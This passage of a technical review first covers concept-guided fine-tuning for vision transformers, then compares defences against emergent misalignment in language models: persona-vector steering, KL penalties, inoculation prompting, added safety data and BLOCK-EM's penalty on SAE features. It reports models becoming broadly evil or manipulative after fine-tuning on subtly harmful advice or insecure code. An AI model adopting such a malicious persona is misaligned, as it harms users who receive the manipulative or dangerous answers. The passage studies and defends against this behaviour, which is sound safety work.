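Suppose two patches show a bird's beak and wing, with relevances of 0.8 and 0.2, and two show the background, with relevances of 0.6 and 0.1. Then L_concept is 0.92 and L_background is 0.51. Raising the wing's relevance to 0.8 would lower L_concept to 0.22, and reducing the first background patch's relevance to 0.1 would lower L_background to 0.11.

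These losses alone would produce tidy relevance maps but a poor classifier, so Elisha and colleagues add a third term, L_class, which rewards the model for being confident in its current prediction. The total loss is 0.4 L_concept + 0.96 L_background + 0.2 L_class. They fine-tuned on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, three from each of 500 classes, half of the dataset's total.

CFT uses a relevance map to locate the evidence in the image and takes its list of concepts from another model, whereas the SAE methods identify concepts inside the network. CFT also needs no labels for the spurious cue, while the CLIP ablation experiments used such labels to choose their features.

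### Results on shifted ImageNet tests

The main tests use photographs that standard ImageNet models misclassify (ImageNet-A), objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints (ObjectNet), artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch). The baselines also use relevance or saliency maps. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise sensitivity to the background, and RRDA uses explanations to create altered training images that preserve the object. On ImageNet-A, the ViT-B model's accuracy was 13.3% before fine-tuning, 15.4% with GradMask, 18.5% with RRR, 25.1% with RRDA and 27.8% with CFT.

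Elisha and colleagues also compared concept masks with masks of the whole object, using the same loss. The table shows percentages for ViT-B from both experiments.

| Test set | Main comparison: original | Main comparison: CFT | Mask comparison: original | Mask comparison: whole object | Mask comparison: CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 13.26 | 27.76 | 16.09 | 24.12 | 26.05 |
| ObjectNet | 33.26 | 54.28 | 35.12 | 41.70 | 42.29 |
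| ImageNet-R | 30.26 | 48.47 | 33.81 | 35.95 | 36.69 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.49 | 37.06 | 35.47 | 36.01 | 36.28 |
| ImageNet validation | 80.41 | 81.35 | 81.53 | 80.25 | 82.57 |

CFT gains 21 points on ObjectNet in the main comparison and 7 in the mask comparison. This gap is far too large to be chance. The main comparison averages five random choices of training classes, but the standard deviations for ViT-B's accuracy are all below one point. The two experiments also give different scores for the original model, before any fine-tuning. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) reports that the original ViT-B scored 16.0% on ImageNet-A, 35.1% on ObjectNet and 33.8% on ImageNet-R. These scores match the mask comparison, so its smaller gains are the safer estimate.

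By that estimate, most of the improvement comes from simply directing the model to the object, which Chefer and colleagues had already done. With human-drawn object masks, also on three images from each of 500 classes, they reached 24.1% on ImageNet-A and 42.2% on ObjectNet. Listing concepts adds about two points on ImageNet-A and less than one on the other shifted sets in the table. Its advantage is clearer on ordinary ImageNet images, where object masks slightly reduce accuracy and concept masks increase it.

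Removing parts of the loss also suggests that, for this kind of shift, avoiding the background matters more than focusing on concepts such as the beak. Full CFT scored 24.11% on ImageNet-A, compared with 24.10% without the reward for relevance on concepts and 19.14% without the background penalty. On ImageNet-R, the concept reward added about two points.

Accuracy also improved on the 500 classes left out of fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, averaged over four models, it rose by 7.3 points for the training classes and by 8.0 for the others. This is good evidence that CFT changes the model's general behavior, beyond what it learns about particular objects. Elisha and colleagues removed only one loss term at a time, so their results do not show how the model would perform after fine-tuning on the same 1,500 images with no relevance loss. GradMask and RRR may also have underperformed, since they were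 designed for full training and Chefer and colleagues had trouble tuning them for this setting.

### Dependence on the segmentation model

CFT uses GroundedSAM to produce masks, so nobody has to draw them by hand. GroundedSAM often misses parts that fill less than 2% of an image, such as a distant bird's beak, and it cannot outline a concept like "aggressive behaviour". Elisha and colleagues run GroundedSAM on 30 images per class (15,000 for the 500 classes) and drop any concept it detects in fewer than 15% of them. Without this filter, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 27.9% to 26.0%. For medical and satellite images, where GPT-4o-mini may not suggest the right concepts, they recommend specialist models or concept lists from experts.

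A mask can also exclude a cue only when the cue is in a separate part of the image. It could exclude the surgical ink around a skin lesion, but not a camera's colour cast, which covers the lesion too. And the list of concepts may include the shortcut. Elisha and colleagues allow useful context as well as parts of the object, and they give water as an example of legitimate evidence for a duck, though water is the spurious cue in the Waterbirds dataset.

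## Steering with persona vectors compared with adding safety data

To teach a model a narrow task without making it broadly harmful, a trainer can steer its activations during training or mix harmless examples into the data. Kaczér and colleagues tried both on the same models and harmful datasets, along with inoculation prompting and two penalties on changing the model. Steering and well-chosen extra data removed almost the same share of emergent misalignment, but steering also often stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

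### Computing a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 as directions that represent character traits such as evil or sycophancy. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so nobody has to search an SAE dictionary for the right feature.

For the "evil" vector, which compares answers under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, a language-model judge first discards the questions on which either prompt failed to produce the intended kind of answer. Let h₊(qᵢ) and h₋(qᵢ) be the model's activations at a given layer, averaged over the tokens of its two answers to question qᵢ. The persona vector for that layer is

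e = (1/N) Σᵢ h₊(qᵢ) − (1/N) Σᵢ h₋(qᵢ)

*Preventative steering* adds αe to the activations at that layer during fine-tuning but not afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues used α = 5.

### Why adding the trait keeps the weights from learning it

In the previous example, the training answers expressed a trait at level 1, so steering by +1 left the weights nothing to learn. Steering by +2 supplies too much of the trait, so training lowers the weights' contribution to −1. Once the steering is removed, the finished model expresses the trait less than it did before fine-tuning.

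Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found this kind of overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on openly evil answers, such as advice on manipulating people, and measured the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. The cosine was +0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with a steering strength of 2, so steering made training push the activations away from the persona vector instead of toward it. After training, the steered model's own activations were less far along the vector than the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning moved them further along it.

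The common explanation that the vector "explains away" the trait, so that the model already predicts the data well, fits only weak steering. The average loss on the evil data was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75 and rose above its unsteered level at the strengths that protected the model best. The minimum comes where training's push along the vector changes sign, because the derivative of the loss with respect to steering strength is the sum of the gradient's components along the vector. Beyond that point, the model fits the data worse, but the protection keeps improving. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained model's evilness was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

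Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly, without steering. When they forced its component along the vector to reduce the trait, evilness after one epoch was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they only deleted that component, evilness was 89.6, so training can teach the trait without pushing the model directly along the vector. Steering therefore relies on a push against the trait, but only partly, since deleting the component in a steered model weakened the protection without removing it.

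Steering in the reverse direction can also reduce the trait in a model that already has it. In a model that had learned to be evil, further training on evil data with this steering produced a trait score 61.0 points lower than the same training without it. Inoculation with prompts drawn from a set of three lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

### Penalties, prompts and extra data

The other methods in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison do not identify a concept inside the model. The KL penalty adds a term to the ordinary training loss:

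L = L_CE + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀)

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the training answers, and D_KL measures how far model θ's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model θ₀ on the same data. With LoRA, the trainer gets the original probabilities by running the model with the update switched off. LDIFS, a method for preserving a model's existing knowledge, penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.

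For inoculation prompting, they used the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant" during training.

They also mixed harmless examples into the fine-tuning data. The simplest version, *Interleaving*, draws them at random from the benign part of WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly synthetic requests and answers. *Interleaving+* ranks the candidates by how much less likely a misaligned model finds the answer than an aligned one. For a request and answer d, the score is

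s(d) = (L_mis(d) − L_al(d)) / (L_al(d) + ε)

L_al is the aligned model's average loss per token of the answer, and L_mis is that loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models. None of these models was trained on the dataset under test, so the method does not require knowing the harmful data in advance.

With ε = 0.1, an answer with losses of 0.8 under the aligned model and 1.4 under the misaligned ones scores 0.67, while one with losses of 1.2 and 1.3 scores 0.08. The first is more useful because a model that becomes misaligned would predict it much worse. The constant ε keeps very short, easy answers from dominating. Without it, losses of 0.01 and 0.05 would give a score of 4 instead of 0.36.

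Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made the model less coherent on general questions, so *Interleaving++* drops answers whose first ten words include terms such as "sorry" or "cannot". The scoring requires trained misaligned models but doesn't use their activations.

### Results on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets: insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. The general test used Betley and colleagues' eight questions in three formats, and the in-domain test used 30 held-out questions for each dataset.

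The table gives percentages for the 7B model. In each pair, the left number is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low, and the right number is the share of misaligned answers to in-domain questions, which should stay high. The last column is the share of incoherent answers to general questions, averaged over the four datasets. The added safety data make up 5% of the fine-tuning set.

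| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 / 2.96 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 1.90 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 / 52.98 | 26.75 / 22.03 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 24.42 / 17.70 | 17.8 |
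| Persona vector | 0.08 / 51.28 | 1.00 / 3.93 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 1.75 / 6.17 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 / 53.17 | 16.46 / 18.07 | 9.75 / 52.47 | 17.88 / 14.67 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving | 0.58 / 51.69 | 2.33 / 21.20 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.38 / 17.23 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 0.30 / 52.80 | 0.79 / 21.73 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 1.26 / 18.23 | 13.4 |

Averaged over the datasets, the persona vector reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% and Interleaving++ by 94.3%, leaving 0.75% and 0.96% of answers misaligned, respectively. This difference is too small to rank the methods when each score comes from a single training run. For the KL penalty on legal advice, Kaczér and colleagues report two scores at the same setting, 2.21% and 2.96%, which are further apart than the averages for the persona vector and Interleaving++.

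The in-domain results differ far more. On legal advice, steering cut the narrow behaviour from 22.73% to 3.93%, while Interleaving++ left it at 21.73%. Steering also removed much of the medical and security behaviour but almost none of the insecure code. This is probably because harmful advice depends more on the evil direction than insecure code does, so steering against the broad trait also blocks the narrow behaviour.

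The in-domain test represents a task that a developer wants the model to learn but that overlaps with the unwanted trait, such as playing a villain in a game. For such a task, steering removes part of what the developer is trying to teach.

Steering is clearly better at preserving coherence. A model trained with Interleaving++ is about three times as likely to give an incoherent answer as a steered model, though still less likely than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. These scores come from GPT-4o-mini, which is cheaper than GPT-4o, the judge Betley and colleagues used. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored a subset with GPT-4o, the absolute scores changed but the methods ranked in the same order.

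### The choice of strength

Steering at α = 5, the strongest setting tried, was chosen because weaker steering protected less well and sometimes made the model incoherent. On insecure code, 55% of general answers were incoherent at α = 1.

A weaker vector does much better on medical advice. At α = 1.5, 1.46% of general answers and 49.53% of in-domain answers were misaligned, nearly the same as with Interleaving++, and only 1.1% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 10.6%. A weaker KL penalty does equally well on insecure code. With λ = 0.03 instead of 0.1, 0.54% of general answers and 50.23% of in-domain answers were misaligned, and 0.6% of general answers were incoherent. So on two of the four datasets, a different setting would remove most of the apparent advantage of added data. However, the right setting differs between datasets, so a trainer would have to find it for each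 one.

On legal and security advice, no steering strength worked well on both tests. Even at α = 1, legal in-domain misalignment fell to 13.67% while 9.46% of general answers remained misaligned, and both results are worse than those of Interleaving++. The evidence in these two domains favours adding data, although *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports that penalising selected SAE features gives a better trade-off than steering, inoculation or a KL penalty.

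LDIFS had almost no effect at any weight from 0.01 to 1, so the penalty may have been too weak even at the largest weight.

### The larger model

In the 32-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning produced more emergent misalignment, up to 40.83% on legal and security advice. Steering at the same α = 5 removed 98% of this misalignment on average, but it also removed nearly all of the in-domain behaviour in domains other than code. For example, steering reduced misaligned medical answers from 64.33% to 3.20%, compared with 59.20% for Interleaving++.

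The added data protected this model less well. Interleaving++ removed 87% of the emergent misalignment on average with 5% added data and 96% with 20%. Choosing the examples also helped less. At 5%, random data removed 82% and did slightly better than Interleaving++ on legal and security advice. Ranking without the filter for refusals was worse than choosing at random. After training on legal advice, it left 13.77% of general answers misaligned, compared with 3.21% for random data. Most of the protection at 5% therefore comes from adding any harmless data, and selecting by loss gap makes a clearer difference when the trainer adds more.

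Kaczér and colleagues also tried random WildGuardMix requests with new answers from the original model. In the 32B model, 5% of such data protected about as well as ordinary random data. At most 4.3% of general answers were incoherent on any dataset, compared with 8.3% for ordinary random data. A developer can do this without training misaligned models for the scoring.

All these methods take little compute. Computing a persona vector takes less than one GPU-hour. Scoring 10,000 candidate examples takes about 0.7 GPU-hours for a 7B model, while a hundred fine-tuning runs take roughly 80 GPU-hours. Adding data also lengthens each run in proportion to the amount added.

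### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models would have to apply a defence to every job, including harmless ones, so Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the methods interfere with ordinary learning. They created OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning, so that "+" can mean multiplication. Models trained with the KL penalty did well on normal arithmetic but scored between 0% and 1% on the three versions with changed symbols, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. Models could still learn these versions with steering, inoculation or added data.

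The KL penalty did not cause this problem on FoQA, a set of questions in Faroese that the original model could not answer at all. The model trained with the penalty scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Steering did even better, averaging 48.9% over five runs, compared with 40.7% without it. It is unclear why steering with an "evil" vector should help with Faroese, but Kaczér and colleagues suggest that it may reduce overfitting.

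Reinforcement learning gave the opposite result. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school maths problems with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33 |
| GRPO | 90.66 |
| GRPO with persona vector, α = 1 | 66.00 |
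| GRPO with persona vector, α = 5 | 38.33 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 87.66 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompt | 91.00 |
| GRPO with 5% added data | 91.30 |
| GRPO with 20% added data | 93.66 |

The two steered results varied by about ten points between runs, but the damage is too large to be chance. Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed training answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own while the vector is applied. The steered models produced few correct answers, which left little good behaviour to reinforce. The inoculated model also had instructions to be evil, but it could evidently still do the maths.

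This experiment measures only the side effects of each defence, because the maths problems do not make a model misaligned. The added data were chosen at random rather than by the loss gap. The experiment also does not rule out steering in all reinforcement learning, because a vector for another trait might interfere less.

### Other tests of persona vectors

Chen and colleagues presented preventative steering as a way to avoid unwanted traits without harming ordinary abilities, and Kaczér and colleagues consider their own results on harmless supervised tasks consistent with that. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues also found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifts a model along a persona vector and how much of the corresponding trait the model then expresses. They proposed measuring training data along these vectors to flag suspicious datasets before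 fine-tuning.

Grant and colleagues' experiments test the original method more closely because they used its training data and most of its settings. Steering with a strength of 2 reduced evilness from 34.3 to 1.3 after training on moderately evil data, but a third of the trait remained after training on intensely evil data. The hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, so the protection varies considerably with the trait. These scores are averages on questions designed to elicit the trait, so they are not comparable with Kaczér and colleagues' percentages.

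They also tested whether steering suppresses a harmless habit learned from the same data. When every evil training answer was in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99.4% of its text in capitals. Steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and higher strengths blocked both the capitals and the evil. Capital letters have nothing to do with evil, so overlap between the trait and the task cannot explain all of the in-domain losses. Inoculation at a similar strength reduced the capitals about as much, to 54.8%, and protected slightly better against evil.

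### Why inoculation prompting did worse here

In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prompting removed only 42% of emergent misalignment in the 7B model and 80% in the 32B model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that almost the same prompt nearly eliminated it in GPT-4.1, over three runs for each of three datasets, and also reported large reductions in the same 32B Qwen model. Kaczér and colleagues do not explain the difference.

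Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers in capitalised Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but often still in capitals. They argue that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to make the model speak it in general. In another experiment, the prompt "You are Bob" had the same effect after the model had learned that Bob speaks Spanish. They also think this explains why Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when the user openly asked for insecure code.

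On this account, a prompt can protect only if it makes the model more likely to produce the training answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a closely related prediction by measuring how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. In four of five cases, prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to give more protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out the behaviour, so they could not be ranked.

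Safety training can make harmful behaviour hard to elicit with a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, before training, inoculation prompts often produced neither the narrow harmful behaviour nor emergent misalignment, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. Asking the model to play a villainous advisor worked better. If Qwen2.5-7B also tends to resist a plain instruction to be evil, the training data would still be unlikely under the model even with that instruction, and the weights would still have to change to fit it.

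Resistance cannot be the whole explanation, because a single prompt gave nearly complete protection on this same model in Grant and colleagues' experiments. Their training answers were openly evil, while those in Kaczér and colleagues' datasets were deliberately subtle. An "evil" prompt makes open cruelty more likely, but it may barely raise the probability of a slightly wrong answer about contract law, especially in a small model. Comparing the model's loss on the legal data with and without the prompt would test this. On Grant and colleagues' evil data, their prompts lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36.

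Prompt wording also matters, though probably less here. Tan and colleagues found that prompts with the word "malicious" worked much better than "You are evil", but Kaczér and colleagues' prompt contains both "malicious" and "evil". Tan and colleagues also count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 50, while Kaczér and colleagues use a cutoff of 30. The higher cutoff counts more answers as misaligned, so it is unlikely to explain Tan and colleagues' better result.

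When the trainer knows the unwanted rule, a well-matched training prompt can also correct a model's reliance on an ordinary spurious cue. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating, then tested it on reviews with the correlation reversed. Telling the model during training to rate reviews that mention ambience higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, without disambiguating data or access to activations. Prompts that named a different concept, such as food, did much worse. SHIFT is meant for cases in which nobody has identified the unwanted cue.

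Training with a fixed prompt complicates all these results because a model can learn to produce what it was taught only when that prompt is present, as Riché and Warncke (2026) show in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Removing the prompt for the test then weakens both wanted and unwanted behaviour, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models can still be misaligned under some other system prompts. This dependence on the prompt may partly explain why inoculation cut in-domain medical misalignment in the 32B model from 64.33% to 44.59%. Riché and Warncke reduce the effect by rephrasing the prompt across examples, but varying the prompt can also weaken the protection. In Grant and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, training with a single prompt left an average score of 5.6, while drawing from three prompts left 41.1.

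## BLOCK-EM: penalising the features behind emergent misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu start from a model that has already become misaligned, whereas a persona vector starts from a trait the trainer has named, such as evil. They look for the SAE features that changed as the model became misaligned. Their method, BLOCK-EM, then repeats the fine-tuning from the original model with a penalty for strengthening those features. With one pass through the data, it prevented most emergent misalignment with little loss of performance on the narrow task. The misalignment came back with longer training.

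### OpenAI's persona features

To find features, BLOCK-EM follows an approach that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed on GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked 1,000 features whose average activation had risen. By steering with each of these, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

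The most powerful of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment by varying amounts. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports almost complete suppression after training on insecure code but not after training on bad legal information. Many of the other features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

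Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also changes the model's answers to everything else. On this account, the broad rule is easy to learn because the model already has a representation for it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Compared with harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories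 about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on content that activates a persona feature is therefore not enough to strengthen it.

Features that weaken during fine-tuning matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 GPT-4o features whose activation fell most. The feature with the largest drop is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in web text it responds to instructional writing. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But suppressing such features in the original GPT-4o often had little effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment, though their absence doesn't seem to cause it. A penalty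 that only stopped the malicious features from rising would not stop these features from weakening.

### Finding features that induce and repair misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an existing SAE of about 131,000 features, trained on the output of layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. They first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice in the ordinary way, which made it broadly misaligned. The search then had three stages:

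1. Run the original and misaligned models on Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts and calculate how much each feature's average activation changed. Keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Test each candidate by steering. If a feature rose during fine-tuning, add it to the original model's activations to see whether misalignment appears (*induction*), and subtract it from the misaligned model's activations to see whether misalignment falls (*repair*). If the feature fell during fine-tuning, reverse the signs. Keep about 40 features from each group.
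3. Try a range of steering strengths for each remaining feature, and find the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Rank the features by their effects at that strength and keep the best 20.

The limit on incoherence is necessary because strong steering can garble the output. In the second stage, the vector added to the original model is 0.7 times as long as a typical activation. Garbled answers don't count as misaligned, so without the limit, a feature whose steering only made the misaligned model incoherent would appear to repair it.

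The basic score for feature k is

S(k) = [M_orig(α_ind) − M_orig(0)] + [M_mis(0) − M_mis(α_rep)]

where M is the percentage of misaligned answers from the original or the misaligned model, and α is the steering strength. Suppose steering raises misalignment in the original model from 0% to 18% and lowers it in the misaligned model from 40% to 30%. The feature then scores 18 + 10 = 28. For the 20 features in their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu required both effects to be above zero and ranked by repair alone, but the two rules gave similar results.

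Both effects need testing because a feature that induces misalignment may not repair it. When Vetter and colleagues steered with about 30 hand-picked features per model, a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning never exceeded 35% in any of their models. Yet the strongest inducing features in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to repair the fine-tuned versions of those models across domains. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning did not predict its effect either, and most of what changes inside a model during harmful fine-tuning has little to do with the harm. On Llama, features drawn at random from those that had changed most produced misaligned answers only 0.06% of the time on average, even at the most effective strength that kept answers coherent, compared with 2.22% for the hand-picked ones.

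This search requires a misaligned model, prompts that expose the problem and a judge that can detect it, whereas SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues describe their study as a fairly easy case because others had already discovered emergent misalignment and a model could grade it. They repeated the first stage using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most, so someone reading that list might have noticed the problem. Confirming that the features cause it would still require a way to measure the bad behaviour.

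### The one-sided penalty

Let K⁺ be the selected features that rose when the model became misaligned, and K⁻ those that fell. BLOCK-EM fine-tunes the original model again with the loss

L = L_SFT + λ L_block

L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ_{k in K⁺} max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ_{k in K⁻} max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)² ]

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. z_k is the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and z_k⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. The average covers the tokens of the training answers, not the prompts.

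Suppose a K⁺ feature has an activation of 0.50 in the frozen copy. If its activation in the trained model rises to 0.53, it adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to L_block. If it falls to 0.40, it adds nothing. For a K⁻ feature, a fall from 0.50 to 0.47 adds 0.0009 and a rise adds nothing. Squaring makes the penalty for small changes very small, so λ has to be large. At λ = 10³, the rise of 0.03 adds 0.9 to the total loss if it occurs on every token. At λ = 10⁵, a rise of only 0.003 adds the same amount.

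Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a feature completely, including whatever the original model used it for, whereas BLOCK-EM lets the model keep using the feature as much as before. Because BLOCK-EM applies a penalty and leaves the activations themselves alone, training has no added vector to cancel. Steering away from the trait does add a vector, and training can overcompensate for it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reported the experiment in which such steering doubled misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt have since repeated it with three training seeds at each of two model sizes. Misalignment again roughly doubled in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter one.

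### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned a model with LoRA for one pass through 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. Two judge models scored its answers to 29 general prompts held out from feature selection. Averaged over three training seeds, ordinary fine-tuning raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. With the penalty at λ = 10³, misalignment reached only 21%, incoherence barely increased, and the model gave bad financial advice about as often as without the penalty. At λ = 10⁵, misalignment was 2.8%, but the judges classed 12% of answers as incoherent, a category that also included satirical and off-topic answers.

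The penalty worked better on the 44 prompts used to select the features than on the 29 held-out prompts. The search therefore overfit slightly. The held-out prompts come from the same two research projects as the selection prompts, so results on them may not show how well the method works on very different questions.

Much of the incoherence at high λ seems to come from the later layers. The penalty acts at layer 20, so its gradient reaches only the weights up to that layer, and layers 21 to 32 can adapt freely to whatever signal remains. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze these later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to what it was without the penalty, even at λ = 5 × 10⁴. The model still learned to give bad financial advice.

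### Using the same features in other domains

To see whether the method needs a new misaligned model and a new search for every dataset, Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the 20 features from the finance experiment and penalised them while fine-tuning on other kinds of bad data, such as harmful health advice and code with security holes. At λ = 1.3 × 10⁴, averaged over six domains and two seeds, misalignment was 93% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, incoherence was 2.72 percentage points higher, and performance on the narrow task was 4.14% lower in relative terms. For example, a model that would have given bad advice in 80% of its in-domain answers would give it in about 77%.

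A set of 20 features may transfer better than a single direction because different datasets can activate different features in the set. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4o, where obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

Features found by searching on health advice also worked for finance. The procedure gave broadly similar results on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own SAE and search. Users of Llama-3.1-8B can skip the search because Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their feature lists. They would need only the SAE and an extra pass through the original model for each batch of training data.

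A larger set of 42 features, drawn from several searches, did even better across the six domains, but the paper gives conflicting figures. Misalignment falls by 95% in one place and about 98% in another, and performance on the narrow task *improves* by either 25% or 40%. The results for the 20-feature set are safer to rely on.

### Which features matter

To check that the choice of features accounts for the improvement, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the finance experiment with other versions of the penalty:

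| What the penalty acts on | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|
| 20 random features | No reduction |
| 20 features that changed most, without steering tests | Partial reduction |
| The selected features, with K⁺ and K⁻ randomly swapped | Much smaller reduction than with the correct signs |
| Only K⁺ or only K⁻ | Smaller reduction than with both |
| Features selected at layer 32 | Much smaller reduction than at layer 20 |

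The random control rules out the possibility that penalising any 20 features would slow training enough to prevent misalignment. The second row shows that the steering tests are worth running. The weaker results for K⁺ or K⁻ alone agree with OpenAI's finding that misalignment involves both stronger malicious features and weaker assistant features. The layer 32 result is less clear, because the SAE for that layer came from the base version of Llama, not the instruction-tuned version.

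No single feature is responsible for the misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised features from one to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13. Penalising only the three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so the drop came from the size of the set. Larger sets generally suppressed misalignment more, but very large ones also tended to weaken performance on the narrow task. Combining a large set with a high λ could make training unstable.

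### Comparison with other methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a KL penalty, and steering the finished model at test time. They varied the strength of each method and plotted the reduction in misalignment against performance on the narrow task, averaged over the six domains. BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than the other methods did at similar levels of narrow-task performance.

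The result is plausible for the KL penalty and preventative steering, which also considerably reduced narrow-task performance in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty applies to every change in the model's outputs, whereas BLOCK-EM penalises only movement in one direction along 20 features. But the effectiveness of inoculation prompting varies greatly with the prompt's wording and the kind of data, so its position in the comparison may partly reflect the prompts chosen.

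The four baselines also don't include adding harmless examples to the training data, which did well in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, or repairing the model afterwards with good data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure examples did. If the aim is to keep the narrow behaviour and remove the broader misalignment, as in BLOCK-EM's tests, good data from an unrelated domain would be the strongest simple baseline.

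### Misalignment returns with longer training

All these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued for several passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers to the held-out prompts were misaligned after two passes.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again. A trainer watching only the two parts of the loss would see nothing wrong. Catching the problem requires testing the model on general questions during training. A trainer who runs those tests could also stop training early, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task before any misalignment appeared.

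Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

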